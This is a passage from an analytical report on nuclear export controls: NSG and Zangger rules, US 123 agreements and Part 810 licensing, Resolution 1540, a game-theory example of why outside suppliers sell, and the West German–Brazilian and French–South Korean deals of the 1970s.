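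The rule also fails if members do not report their refusals. GAO's *Nonproliferation*, a 2002 audit of four export control groups including the NSG, found that "not all regime members share complete and timely information" on what they refuse and approve, as quoted by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Members keep denial notifications confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether reporting has improved since then.

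Members have been just as discreet about approvals. The Zangger Committee agreed in the 1970s that its members would exchange annual returns on their exports and export licences to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT. According to the committee's history in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection, the returns circulate each April, only among members. They would be among the most useful records for studying sales to states outside the treaty.

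A government that approves the machine tool will often attach conditions. The licence may name the building where the tool has to stand, or forbid the buyer to move or resell it without permission. In the 2025 fiscal year, American officials carried out 54 checks before shipment and 1,786 after it. These 1,840 checks took place in 73 countries and amounted to about six for every hundred applications, though the Bureau of Industry and Security does not say how many involved nuclear-related goods. An inspector can confirm that the tool is in the required place, but it is much harder to confirm what the factory has made with it.

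### A reactor sale

For a reactor, the two governments have to reach an agreement before the company can ship anything. American law allows significant nuclear exports, such as reactors and their fuel, only to countries that have a "123 agreement" with the United States, named after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The section sets nine criteria:

1. Safeguards continue on everything the United States transfers, and on nuclear material produced with it, even if the agreement ends.
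2. A partner that is a non-nuclear-weapon state keeps full-scope safeguards.
3. The partner uses none of it for nuclear explosives or for any other military purpose.
4. The United States can demand the return of its exports if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.
5. The partner passes nothing on without American consent.
6. The partner gives the material adequate physical protection.
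7. The partner does not enrich or reprocess the material without American consent.
8. The United States approves in advance the places where the partner stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
9. The same conditions apply to material and plants that the partner produces with sensitive American technology.

Several of the nine criteria go beyond the NSG's guidelines, especially the American veto over enrichment and reprocessing. But the veto applies only to material with an American connection, so a partner could still enrich uranium from another supplier in a plant with no such connection. None of the criteria requires a partner to give up enrichment, which became important in the Saudi agreement.

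The President submits the agreement to Congress. If it meets all nine criteria, it can take effect without a vote after 90 days of continuous session. Congress can block it by passing a joint resolution, but the President can veto that resolution, so opponents would usually need two-thirds of both houses. If the President has exempted the agreement from any of the criteria, Congress has to vote in favour before it can take effect. An agreement in force does not authorise any particular shipment.

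The company will want to discuss its designs with the buyer long before it ships a reactor. The law firm Steptoe warns that even a feasibility study or a bid may contain controlled information. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Energy Department that handles these exports, sets out the law in its *Annual Report on Part 810 Processing* (2021). Americans may not help, even indirectly, to produce "special nuclear material" (plutonium and enriched uranium) abroad without either specific permission under a 123 agreement or authorization from the Secretary of Energy under a regulation called Part 810.

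The Secretary of Energy has given a general authorisation for some destinations, so a company can transfer ordinary reactor technology there without applying and report it afterwards. A company needs a specific authorisation for other destinations, and for sensitive activities such as reprocessing wherever the buyer is. Under the regulation, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, the Secretary can act only with the State Department's agreement and after consulting the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the departments of Commerce and Defense. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restrictions on general and specific authorization* (2022) states that neither kind of authorisation permits a company to share classified information or to assist work it has reason to know is meant for a nuclear explosive.

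In April 2026 the U.S. Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, added Thailand to the destinations covered by a general authorisation. His department announced the change in June and put the total at 51. An American reactor company can now give a Thai utility much of the technical information it needs without waiting for approval, and the government learns about the transfer from the company's reports.

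The reactor and its fuel need licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission under a separate regulation, Part 110. The State Department gives the commission the executive branch's judgement of the sale, and the commission must find, among other things, that the export would not harm American security. Any dual-use equipment for the plant goes through the Commerce Department, as the machine tool did. According to Steptoe, a single power station can need authorisation under all three systems, and the company has to work out which one covers each pump, drawing and training course.

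### Delay and enforcement under Part 810

Companies complain most about how long Part 810 authorisation takes, and official audits confirm the delays. GAO's *Nuclear Commerce* (2014) examined all 89 specific authorisations that the Energy Department granted from 2008 to 2013. The department aimed to finish each of the first two stages of review in 30 days. The median time was 71 days for the first stage, 105 for the second and 125 for the final stage, which had no target. One application spent 1,035 days in the first stage.

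The process has since become faster. NNSA's *Report to Congress on Transfers to Covered Countries* (2021) says that the 15 specific authorisations approved in the 2020 fiscal year took nine months on average, and that processing times had fallen by nearly half since 2016. The count starts only when the applicant has supplied all the necessary information, so a company's actual wait may be longer. The improvement may come partly from easier cases. Morgan Lewis' *NNSA Issues Part 810 Report to Congress for FY 2020* (2021) notes that an earlier fall in the average coincided with more applications for "deemed exports", in which a company shares technology with a foreign national, often its own employee. The law firm could not tell how much of that fall came from greater efficiency.

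The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American industry's trade association, argues that these delays lose orders. NEI's *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports* says the average wait rose from 130 days in the 1990s to almost 400 by the time of the study. NEI's *Export Control Reform* says other leading suppliers take between five weeks and three months to grant an equivalent authorisation. The comparison depends on what counts as equivalent, and it comes from a group whose members want faster approvals. If it is roughly right, members of the same group apply the same guidelines at very different speeds, which gives a buyer in a hurry a reason to choose another supplier.

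The audit found enforcement weaker than the paperwork suggested. Energy Department officials relied mainly on companies' own reports and analysed fewer than one in ten of them in depth. They told GAO that the department had never taken formal action over a breach of Part 810, and the Justice Department knew of no prosecutions from the years the auditors reviewed. The Energy Department's lawyers later concluded that it had no power to impose civil fines. Congress gave it that power in 2018.

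As of 2014, an American company could wait most of a year for permission under Part 810, but it ran little risk of punishment if it went ahead without asking. Most large nuclear companies probably complied anyway, since they need the government's goodwill for every later sale, but a small consultancy with one foreign client has less to lose.

### What Resolution 1540 adds

Governments outside the NSG are free to ignore its guidelines, but since April 2004 they have had a duty to control exports. That month the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, after the exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every UN member. The resolution requires all states to maintain "appropriate effective" controls on exports, transit and transshipment of goods related to nuclear,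 chemical and biological weapons, and to punish violations.

The resolution leaves each state to decide what is appropriate. It defines the goods it covers partly by reference to "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", which suggests the suppliers' lists without naming them, and it encourages states to draw up national lists. The NSG offers its lists for this purpose and says in the IAEA circular of May 2026 that applying them helps a government meet its obligations under the resolution. A government can instead write a shorter list and still claim to comply.

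The resolution also does not specify which sales a state must refuse. It does not require full-scope safeguards, as the NSG does, so a state could set up a proper licensing office and then license a reactor for a buyer that refuses those safeguards. The Security Council committee that oversees the resolution cannot impose sanctions and spends much of its effort matching states that need help with those that offer it. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for the resolution but objected that the Council could not legislate for the world.

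The resolution does more against smugglers than against governments that want to sell. Before 2004, a trader who shipped centrifuge parts through a country with no export control law might have broken no law there. A country without such a law now breaches a UN obligation, though one that passes a law may still have too few customs officers to enforce it.

### Transshipment and intangible transfers

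An exporter may apply in good faith for a licence to send goods to a trading company in a port city, which may then send them elsewhere. The officials who approved the sale can refuse that company's next order, but by then the goods have gone. Stopping them in transit depends on the port authorities, who may see only a container and a vague description of its contents. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has published a good-practice paper on brokering and transshipment, and its licensing and enforcement experts meet to compare methods. The group also counts a state as a potential supplier if controlled goods pass through it, so a port state with no nuclear industry can apply to join.

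Technology is even harder to track because it can cross a border without passing through customs. Steptoe lists ordinary ways a company can break the rules: a video meeting, a shared cloud folder, an email to a subcontractor, or a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same American office. All of these can count as exports under American law. The government usually learns of such a transfer only if the company reports it, somebody informs on the company, or investigators later obtain its records. NSG members finished revising their good-practice paper on intangible transfers in 2025, but such advice mainly helps companies that are trying to comply.

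### What the records leave out

Licensing statistics show how many applications a government handled and how long it took. They are much less useful for judging whether controls prevented dangerous sales, because most such sales are either abandoned before anyone applies for a licence or bypass the licensing office.

A count of refusals can miss much of the effect of export controls, even among companies that applied. In the 2019 fiscal year the Energy Department received 36 applications for specific authorisation under Part 810 and closed 48, some of them left over from earlier years. Morgan Lewis' *NNSA Issues Part 810 Report to Congress for FY 2019* (2020) reports that the Secretary approved 24 and denied four. The other 20 ended without either decision. Some of those applicants may have lost the contract, but others may have withdrawn because they expected a refusal.

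General authorisations also remove routine exports from the pool of applications. An American company that sends ordinary reactor technology to Thailand now files a report instead of an application, so the number of applications may fall while trade grows. In the 2020 fiscal year, NNSA reviewed 568 reports on generally authorised activities, compared with 15 specific authorisations.

Europe publishes more about refusals, though its figures cover all dual-use goods. EU countries refused 487 transactions in 2024 because of security risks in their end use, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026). Mulassano (2026) values the refused sales at €200 million, against €77.6 billion authorised, and counts 18,549 specific licences. On those figures, authorities refused about one in 39 of the sales they decided individually. Two years earlier, they refused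 831 sales, worth €0.98 billion, according to Comsure's *EU's first report on dual-use goods export patterns by EU member states* (2025). The published totals don't show whether refusals fell because officials became more lenient, exporters stopped applying for hopeless cases, or fewer suspicious buyers came to Europe. "Global" authorisations, each of which can cover many shipments, make up 47% of the authorised value, and the European Commission cannot give a precise breakdown of them by item or destination.

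Refusal rates are hard to interpret because a strict licensing system deters some buyers from applying. In a hypothetical example, a hundred dubious buyers want to order from each of two countries. The first country is known to be strict, so 95 of them never apply, and officials refuse the other five. The second is known to be lax, so all hundred apply, and officials refuse five and approve 95. Both countries report five refusals. The second reports more approvals, but the dubious ones are hard to distinguish from thousands of legitimate ones.

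Officials and outside specialists who know some of the confidential cases tend to think that controls work. According to Boese's *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak*, the auditors noted that experts credited the four supplier groups with keeping dangerous goods from troublesome governments. The experts' opinion deserves some weight because they had seen more than the public has, but many of them worked in the system they were judging. Five years later, GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2007) found that American efforts against nuclear smuggling networks needed better data on the risks and the results.

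Penalty figures are also hard to interpret, because investigators count only the violations they find. The Bureau of Industry and Security presents its $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025, up from $10 million the year before, as proof of much stronger enforcement. One settlement accounted for $95 million of that. It was with Cadence Design Systems, which had sold chip-design software and hardware to restricted parties in China. The bureau says those exports were critical to China's nuclear weapons modernisation, but the buyers already had them when it imposed the penalty.

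## Why a state outside the group may refuse to comply

An outside supplier that takes an order NSG members have refused can defend the sale by pointing out that it never agreed to the guidelines, or by arguing that they are unfair to developing countries. It may also want the revenue from the sale.

### The legal argument

The NSG's guidelines do not bind even its own members under international law, so they cannot bind anyone else. Even if the guidelines became a treaty, a state that did not join it would have no obligations under it without consenting to them, according to Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 35, the state must accept such an obligation expressly and in writing. A non-member that declares adherence to the guidelines does so in a letter, but it is making a political promise, which the government can withdraw.

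Rules can also become law through custom, if states generally follow them and believe the law requires them to. That would be hard to show for the NSG guidelines, since the group's chair called them "voluntary" in 2026.

Suppliers outside the group have still accepted other duties. Nearly all of them have joined the NPT, so Article III.2 applies to their sales. But that article does not require full-scope safeguards, so an NPT party outside the group could lawfully make some sales that an NSG member should refuse. Such a sale would break a political commitment, because the treaty parties endorsed those safeguards in 1995.

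India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so Article III.2 does not apply to their exports. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 does apply, but its ban on helping others acquire nuclear weapons covers only non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. If one of these three governments openly licensed a sale to another government, it would probably not breach the resolution. The Security Council can prohibit sales to a particular country, as it has for North Korea, but only through a separate decision.

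Supporters of the guidelines distinguish legal obligations from recommendations in their wording. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) sets out proposals for the 2026 NPT review conference from eleven governments (despite the name), all of them NSG members. They refer to the "obligations of all States" to implement Resolution 1540, but use weaker language for rules that go further than the treaty. New supply "should" require full-scope safeguards, and they "urge" all states to require an Additional Protocol as well. The outsider's legal argument is therefore largely correct about what the guidelines add to the treaty, but it does not mean that an outsider may sell whatever it likes.

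### The cartel complaint

Critics in many developing countries call the group a cartel. They say it narrows the right under Article IV of the NPT to use nuclear energy peacefully "without discrimination" and to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge.

Suppliers tend to add conditions over time. The Vienna Group of Ten wants to make an Additional Protocol a condition of all new supply to non-nuclear-weapon states, arguing that the protocol is now part of the standard for verifying Article III. States are legally free to decline a protocol, and by the group's count 142 had one in force in 2024. Under this proposal, a treaty party without one could lose access to new reactors even if it had broken no promise.

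The same governments describe the Article IV right as one that states exercise in conformity with Articles I, II and III. The treaty's text mentions only Articles I and II, which deal with transferring and acquiring weapons. Adding Article III makes safeguards a condition of the right itself. The group did not invent this wording, which the treaty's parties accepted in 1995, but it shows how a right can become narrower without an amendment.

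Developing countries have continued to resist such additions. In statements to the IAEA's board in March 2026, the G-77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, said jointly with China that safety and security considerations for small modular reactors must not become "preconditions" for peaceful use. This principle conflicts with the NSG's criteria for enrichment sales, two of which require commitments on physical protection and safety, although the passage was not about the NSG. The ambassadors of India and Saudi Arabia delivered the statements. Of the two countries, only Saudi Arabia can invoke Article IV, because the article gives rights only to parties to the treaty and India is not one.

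Members reply that conditions on exports make civil trade possible, because governments would sell much less if they expected buyers to divert what they bought. They can also point out that a right to take part in the "fullest possible" exchange does not oblige a particular seller to accept a particular order. Most trade continues, and a treaty party under full safeguards can seek bids for a reactor from several members, which compete on price, financing and speed. Unlike an ordinary cartel, which restricts supply to raise its members' prices, the NSG does not set prices or share out customers, and its members lose some sales because of its rules.

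This reply works better for reactors than for enrichment and reprocessing. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, traced the suppliers of 1,445 research and power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She found that sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after the NSG formed, and that later trade was largely in reactors under safeguards. She approvingly calls the group a "highly effective suppliers' cartel". Whatever the members intended, states that already enrich uranium have kept a technology that others can rarely buy. A country that wants enrichment only for fuel has a real grievance, though a seller would struggle to tell it from a country that wants a bomb.

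Even if accepted in full, the complaint would justify only some sales. It would support selling a safeguarded enrichment plant to a treaty party with a clean record, but not selling a plant to a buyer that refuses inspection, because the NPT requires inspection too.

### An invented example

A sale that helps another country build nuclear weapons can harm the seller too, so it is not obvious why a state outside the group would want to make one. The following example and its numbers are invented for illustration.

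A buyer that does not meet the NSG's conditions offers a contract worth 10 in profit. Member A and outsider B can both supply the buyer. If either sells, A suffers harm of 12, perhaps because the buyer threatens one of its allies. B has less at stake in the region and suffers harm of 4. If both sell, they split the profit, and the harm to each stays the same.

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
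| **A refuses** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −12, B gets 6 |
| **A sells** | A gets −2, B gets −4 | A gets −7, B gets 1 |

B does better by selling, whatever A does. If A refuses, B gets 6 by selling and 0 by refusing. If A sells, B suffers the harm either way, so it gets 1 by taking half the contract and −4 by staying out. A would prefer that nobody sold, but once it expects B to sell, it gets −12 by following the guidelines and −7 by selling too, so both sell. American officials had a similar fear about France and the Zangger Committee in 1974.

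B gets 1 when both sell and 0 when neither does, so B, unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, does not prefer mutual restraint to mutual selling. A therefore cannot appeal to a shared interest in restraint and has to change what B stands to gain or lose. While A refuses to sell, B gains 6 by selling, so B will hold back only for a payment above 6 or under threat of a penalty above 6. Mutual restraint would improve A's result from −7 to 0, so A would pay up to 7 for it. A bargain is possible, but only for a payment between 6 and 7. If the harm to B were 2 instead of 4, B would want more than 8, which A would not pay.

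If the harm to B exceeded 10, B would refrain without being asked, as long as it expected A to refrain too. If A sold, B would still gain by selling too and taking half the profit, because the harm would occur either way. Many NSG members are probably in this position with one another. They prefer restraint but need some confidence that the others will refrain too. Denial notifications and the no-undercut rule help provide that confidence, but neither reassures members about B.

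A's reputation also affects how much B can demand for its restraint. If everyone knows that A will follow the guidelines even if B sells, A gets −12 without a bargain, so it would pay up to 12 to prevent the sale. If A can instead see B's offer and match it before the buyer signs, B can expect only 1 from selling, so a payment slightly above 1 is enough. Strict compliance therefore makes A easier for an outsider to exploit, even though it also makes other members trust A more.

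Paying for restraint becomes much harder if there is a second outsider, C, with the same gains and losses as B. A would have to pay each of them more than 6, or more than 12 in total. If all three sold and split the profit equally, A would get about −8.7, so restraint by everyone is worth only about 8.7 to A. With these numbers, A can afford to pay one outsider but not two.

The example covers one contract, whereas governments usually deal with one another for decades. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon models an agreement in which governments first bargain over terms and then enforce them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Expecting a long relationship makes enforcement easier, because a government that cheats risks losing future cooperation. But it also gives governments more reason to hold out for good terms, since they will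 live with those terms for years. An outsider that expects the supplier rules to last may therefore delay accepting them in the hope of a better offer. France got a good deal this way in 1975, when the other suppliers needed it to take part.

### Why some suppliers have less to fear

A and B behave differently in the example mainly because the sale harms A three times as much as B. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, offers a theory of why such harms differ. He studies "sensitive" nuclear assistance, the kind most useful for making weapons, and starts from the idea that the spread of nuclear weapons threatens powerful states more than weak ones. A country that could send its army into the buyer's territory loses much of that freedom if the buyer gets a bomb, so it is harmed more than a country that never had that option.

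He draws three predictions from this. States are less likely to give sensitive help to a country over which they can project military power. They are more likely to help a country with which they share an enemy, because much of the harm will fall on that enemy. And they are less likely to help anyone if they are vulnerable to pressure from a superpower, which has reason to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons everywhere.

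A sale that would otherwise harm the seller can benefit it if the seller and buyer share an enemy. Suppose B expects the buyer's bomb to tie down B's main rival, and values this at 3. B would then gain 13 by selling alone, more than A would pay even if A were fully committed to the guidelines. Kroenig's theory implies that a state's wars and alliances matter more than whether it belongs to a supplier group. He uses the same reasoning in his later book to challenge the common view that poor states sell nuclear technology because they are desperate for hard currency.

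A review in Pacific Affairs objects that any theory of proliferation has very few cases to work with and that Kroenig's definitions reduce the number further. It also discusses Soviet help for China's weapons programme from 1958 to 1960, which is awkward for Kroenig's theory because the Soviet Union could project power against China. Kroenig explains the help as a reluctant effort to hold together an alliance against the United States. That may be correct, but if a common enemy can outweigh military reach, the theory needs a way to predict when it will.

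Commercial motives probably matter more for ordinary reactors. Jeffrey Lantis examined the surge in bilateral nuclear cooperation agreements during the "nuclear renaissance", a period of renewed interest in nuclear power. He concluded that economic competition shaped suppliers' bids for civil projects at least as much as strategic goals did. This fits Kroenig's view, because a government may sell a reactor mainly to win business and provide an enrichment plant mainly to strengthen a friend. If so, an outsider might accept money to give up a reactor sale but would be less likely to accept it in return for not helping an ally enrich uranium.

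### How buyers use competition

Gheorghe puts more weight on competition among sellers. Her nuclear market consists of buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to stop the spread of weapons. When several suppliers want the same contract, the buyer can play them off against one another for a lower price, a better product and looser conditions. More sellers also give the buyer more chances to find one with weak conditions, though Gheorghe's illustration exaggerates this leverage. She calculates that a buyer who sets four of ten possible suppliers against each other can choose among 210 combinations, but there are still only ten sellers.

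India's early nuclear purchases are her main example. In July 1955, while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's atomic energy programme, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials neither confirmed nor denied reaching an agreement there, and later told the Americans about the benefits the Soviet Union could provide. India also let Britain, Canada and France know that they had competition. It obtained better technology on better terms and refused international safeguards on imported facilities in favour of separate arrangements with each supplier.

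The United States and the Soviet Union both worried about an Indian bomb. Each still wanted to sell India nuclear technology, partly because it expected someone else to sell anyway and feared that its rival would do too little to prevent a bomb. American technology then helped India build the reprocessing plant that produced its first plutonium in 1964.

Great powers can stop this kind of bidding by organising suppliers into a cartel. Gheorghe expects them to do this best when one power dominates, less well when there are two, and worst when there are several. In the last two cases, she expects intense rivalry to make it harder still. She counts ten states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2014. Seven did so by 1974, while the superpowers were bitter rivals and before the NSG existed. Two more followed between 1975 and 1990, as the superpowers began to cooperate. After 1990,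 when the United States had no equal, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave up its own.

Some suppliers stay out of a cartel because they can earn more by offering terms that its members cannot. Gheorghe argues that a single dominant power can often impose its terms on them anyway, but that this becomes harder as other powers catch up. She expects rivalry among the United States, China and Russia to weaken the NSG from within while outside suppliers undermine it. In her book *Market of Doom*, she repeats the warning that the conditions of the early Cold War are returning.

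Her pattern fits the dates well, but the NSG was a looser body than her theory requires. In the cartel she describes, any member can block a transfer, whereas the NSG's no-undercut rule only requires members to consult each other. Much of the slowdown she attributes to the cartel also happened during the group's long gap in meetings, before it required full-scope safeguards.

Romania's experience suggests that suppliers inside the group still competed for buyers. In the 1970s its government wanted "hot cells", shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium from spent fuel. It approached several Western suppliers, and in 1978 it bought from a French company that offered a much better price and less intrusive inspections than its American competitor. France and the United States were both NSG members by then. But Romania stopped buying nuclear technology from the West after this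 purchase because the terms were becoming too strict for it, a point Gheorghe emphasises.

Her figures on transfers also count only whole facilities, so they would exclude component trade such as Iraq's dual-use purchases. A fall in sales of complete plants could therefore partly reflect a shift to buying parts.

In a review of her article, Early (2020) thinks simpler explanations account for the same trends. The NPT, nuclear-weapon-free zones and later Resolution 1540 all made proliferation harder over the same decades, whatever the distribution of power. Suppliers also learned from experience. The United States promoted nuclear technology abroad in the 1950s before it understood the risks, and India's 1974 test shocked everyone who had done the same. If this learning mainly explains why suppliers became more cautious, renewed great-power rivalry would not necessarily bring back the old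 market.

### When great powers enforce the rules together

A penalty above 6 would stop B, but someone has to impose it. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) examine when superpowers will impose such penalties. They write about states that might build nuclear weapons rather than states that might sell the means to build them, but much of the reasoning applies to both.

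Coe and Vaynman argue that preventing widespread proliferation requires the superpowers to collude in coercing some states. If only one superpower enforces the rules, it bears the whole burden and the other can take advantage of it. But coercion is burdensome even when they share it, so most states have to comply voluntarily, under what Coe and Vaynman call a "grand bargain". Part of the reason they do, according to the historian Hal Brands's review in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), is that states give up nuclear weapons more readily if they expect the great powers to keep their rivals from getting them.

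On this account, an outside supplier is in a weak position when the great powers agree and few other states refuse to comply, because it cannot turn to one power for protection from another and the powers can concentrate their pressure on it. Its position improves if the great powers disagree, or if too many suppliers ignore the rules for anyone to punish them all.

Coe and Vaynman support their theory with evidence that the superpowers colluded in negotiating and enforcing the NPT, and with data on how they reacted when states failed to join or comply. They trace the collusion to the superpowers' early experience of proliferation disrupting their alliances. Another reviewer in the same forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti, thinks they neglect the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the need both superpowers felt to stabilise Europe once each could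 destroy the other.

If Nuti is right that the superpowers cooperated mainly to settle the situation in Europe, their successors may not cooperate merely because they all dislike proliferation. Any such effort would now have to include China. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that rivalry among the United States, Russia and China is already eroding the system, and proposes practical cooperation among them to repair it.

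### Ways to change an outsider's choice

Offering membership is the friendliest way to influence an outside supplier. Members get a say in the rules and access to each other's denial notifications, so the offer will attract a supplier that values these benefits more than the sales it would give up. But each new member also gets a veto, so admitting a reluctant supplier to restrain it may make the rules harder to tighten later.

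A member can make side payments in cash, reactors, fuel, aid or better political relations. The superpowers used both bribes and threats to get some of their clients to sign the NPT. But if outsiders are paid, other states may see a reason to develop something they can be paid not to sell. The cost also rises with every outsider, as the example with C showed.

Sanctions are cheaper when the threat alone works, because the government never has to impose them. It can also threaten several outsiders at once. But the outsider has to believe the threat and expect to be caught. If B thinks A has only an even chance of discovering the sale, the penalty has to exceed 12 instead of 6. A also has to be willing to bear the cost of imposing sanctions, which can be high if B is an important trading partner.

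Withholding trade is a narrower penalty. It mainly affects outsiders that buy fuel or reactor parts from members, particularly those whose power stations depend on them. The threat works only if the main suppliers act together, since one willing member can supply what the others withhold. It has little effect on a supplier that makes its own equipment and fuel.

Security pressure can be stronger than any of these. The Cato Institute's *Exporting the Bomb*, a short account of Kroenig's argument, explains that superpowers are most successful at stopping nuclear exports from countries that depend on them. A government that relies on a superpower for its defence will rarely risk the relationship for one nuclear sale, but one that already regards the superpower as an enemy has no such protection to lose.

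A superpower may also have more urgent uses for its influence. Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, as explaining that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme, but "we will now set that aside for the time being". In this case Pakistan was seeking the bomb, but a superpower can make the same choice about a useful ally that sells nuclear technology.

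Governments can apply many of the same pressures to the buyer. They can threaten sanctions, destroy the buyer's facilities, or withdraw protection from an ally that seeks the bomb. Gheorghe doubts that these measures are enough on their own, because a buyer that can still find a willing supplier can replace what it has lost. She therefore thinks a working cartel is the best way to prevent proliferation.

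### Testing the theories

These theories explain why an outsider might sell or refrain, but not how large the gains and harms are. Nobody can observe how much harm a government expects from a sale. An outsider that makes no sensitive sales may fear the consequences, be responding to a private threat or payment, or have no customers. An analyst can easily choose numbers afterwards that fit any of these explanations, so an example like the one above can show that a motive is sufficient, but not that anyone acted on it.

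The theories also treat each supplier as a single decision-maker. Gheorghe counts only governments as suppliers, because companies need official approval to export nuclear technology. But smugglers export without approval, and some officials may sell without their government's knowledge. A penalty on the government may not affect these sellers unless the government can find and control them.

Some of the disagreement should become easier to settle with time. Gheorghe's data end in 2014, just as she believes American dominance was ending, so they cannot test her prediction about a world with several great powers. Early suggested in 2020 that a sharp increase in proliferation and in transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology over the following 10 to 20 years would favour her theory over his alternatives.

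## What reluctant and outside suppliers have done

By the mid-1970s the United States could no longer decide alone who got nuclear technology. A 1977 GAO audit found that American companies had won 42% of the available reactor export orders since 1972, a much smaller share than before. France and West Germany had become their main rivals in light-water reactors, the most common type. President Gerald Ford (1976) conceded in a statement on nuclear policy that no nation could realistically hope to control the spread of reprocessing by itself. The United States had to persuade other suppliers to hold back or their customers not to buy.

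### West Germany and Brazil

On 27 June 1975, a few months before the London suppliers agreed on their guidelines, West Germany signed an agreement with Brazil, which had refused to join the NPT. West Germany promised eight power reactors over 15 years, along with enrichment and reprocessing plants. In *From Bonn with love*, which is based on German and Brazilian archives, Bandarra (2021) puts the deal's value at about 12 billion Deutschmarks, making it the largest single export in German history.

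In Bandarra's account, West Germany's reasons for the deal were mostly domestic. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had just taken over a shaky coalition during an economic crisis, and his government expected the deal to create more than 100,000 jobs. The country's reactor builder wanted a foothold in a market that American companies dominated. Brazil no longer trusted the United States to supply fuel. In June 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission had gone back on commitments to deliver enriched uranium to several customers, including Brazil's first nuclear power station. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, this convinced Brazilian officials that they needed to enrich uranium themselves, with another supplier's help.

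Brazil wanted gas centrifuges, the most efficient way to enrich uranium. West Germany had developed them with Britain and the Netherlands in a consortium called Urenco, and both partners vetoed the export. West Germany instead offered the "jet nozzle," an experimental process that used enormous amounts of electricity. The Wilson Center credits American officials with pressing for this change, while Bandarra puts more weight on the veto, which he says the United States encouraged. Peter Hermes, the chief German negotiator, also thought selling centrifuges was dangerous. He expected the nozzle to be hard to misuse because it was inefficient, but South Africa later used nozzle technology in making nuclear explosives.

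Henry Kissinger did little to stop the rest of the agreement. He feared that France would take West Germany's place if it withdrew, and he didn't want to push Brazil away. Jimmy Carter, as president-elect, pressed West Germany to drop the deal, or at least to wait until the London suppliers had negotiated a moratorium on enrichment and reprocessing exports. His advisers thought the safeguards Brazil had accepted in February 1976 would not stop it from copying the German plants and running the copies without inspection.

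Schmidt's government refused, saying that it had to honour a signed contract. One of its negotiators also argued that further restrictions would violate the spirit of the NPT, which was an odd defence because Brazil had rejected the treaty. The government could more reasonably say that the deal followed the London guidelines. In June 1977 it said that it would license no more exports of reprocessing plants for the time being, but it kept the Brazilian contract.

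The Dutch had more leverage, because Brazil's reactors would need Urenco fuel until the jet nozzle worked, and each Urenco partner had to agree to the sale. The Dutch government at first demanded that Brazil join the NPT. It also feared that American retaliation over the deal would hurt its enrichment plant at Almelo. In 1978 it settled for less. Brazil would store its plutonium under West German supervision, the Dutch and the British could visit the store on request, and Brazil would re-export reprocessed material only with West Germany's consent.

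West Germany never cancelled its agreement with Brazil, and the CIA reported around the time of the Brazilian president's 1978 visit to Bonn that both sides were still committed to it. But cooperation had almost stopped by the end of the decade. The Wilson Center blames rising costs, technical and administrative trouble, foreign pressure and declining German support for nuclear power. Only one of the eight planned reactors was finished, and it began operating in 2000.

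Brazil kept pursuing enrichment, and in 1978 it began a "parallel" programme, free of safeguards, to develop its own enrichment process, a nuclear-powered submarine and nuclear explosives. It bought what it could on the international market and looked for other partners, including China. The Wilson Center treats the programme as partly a response to problems with the German deal. If Brazil had received centrifuges in 1975, it might have been content with inspected plants, or it might have copied the centrifuges for the parallel programme. The veto denied Brazil the better technology for some years, but it also removed a reason to accept inspection.

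### France and South Korea

In October 1974 the French atomic energy commission, the CEA, agreed to provide South Korea with reprocessing technology, and a French company signed a contract the following April. South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, doubted that American troops would stay. He told The Washington Post in June 1975 that his country would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost the protection of American nuclear weapons. By then Washington already knew of a secret programme. The National Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Ambitions* (2017) traces the discovery to a CIA officer in Seoul early that year.

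The sale broke no rule. South Korea ratified the NPT in the spring of 1975, and the IAEA's board approved safeguards for the plant that September. Even the full-scope safeguards condition that Canada wanted and France was blocking would have allowed the sale.

American officials therefore looked for things South Korea wanted more than the plant. One was a loan for Kori-2, its second American-built power reactor. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* reported that staff in Washington had agreed to warn Seoul that the loan was at risk. A later memorandum in the National Security Archive proposed telling the Koreans that going ahead would cost them $249 million in reactor credits. The United States would also refuse to let them reprocess American fuel, which made the plant much less useful.

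Canada was willing to risk its sale of a heavy-water reactor to South Korea to stop the reprocessing plant. It had already dropped talks on a research reactor at Washington's request and made South Korea's ratification of the NPT a condition of the larger sale. It then told Seoul that it could not supply the reactor without an assurance that the plant would not be built.

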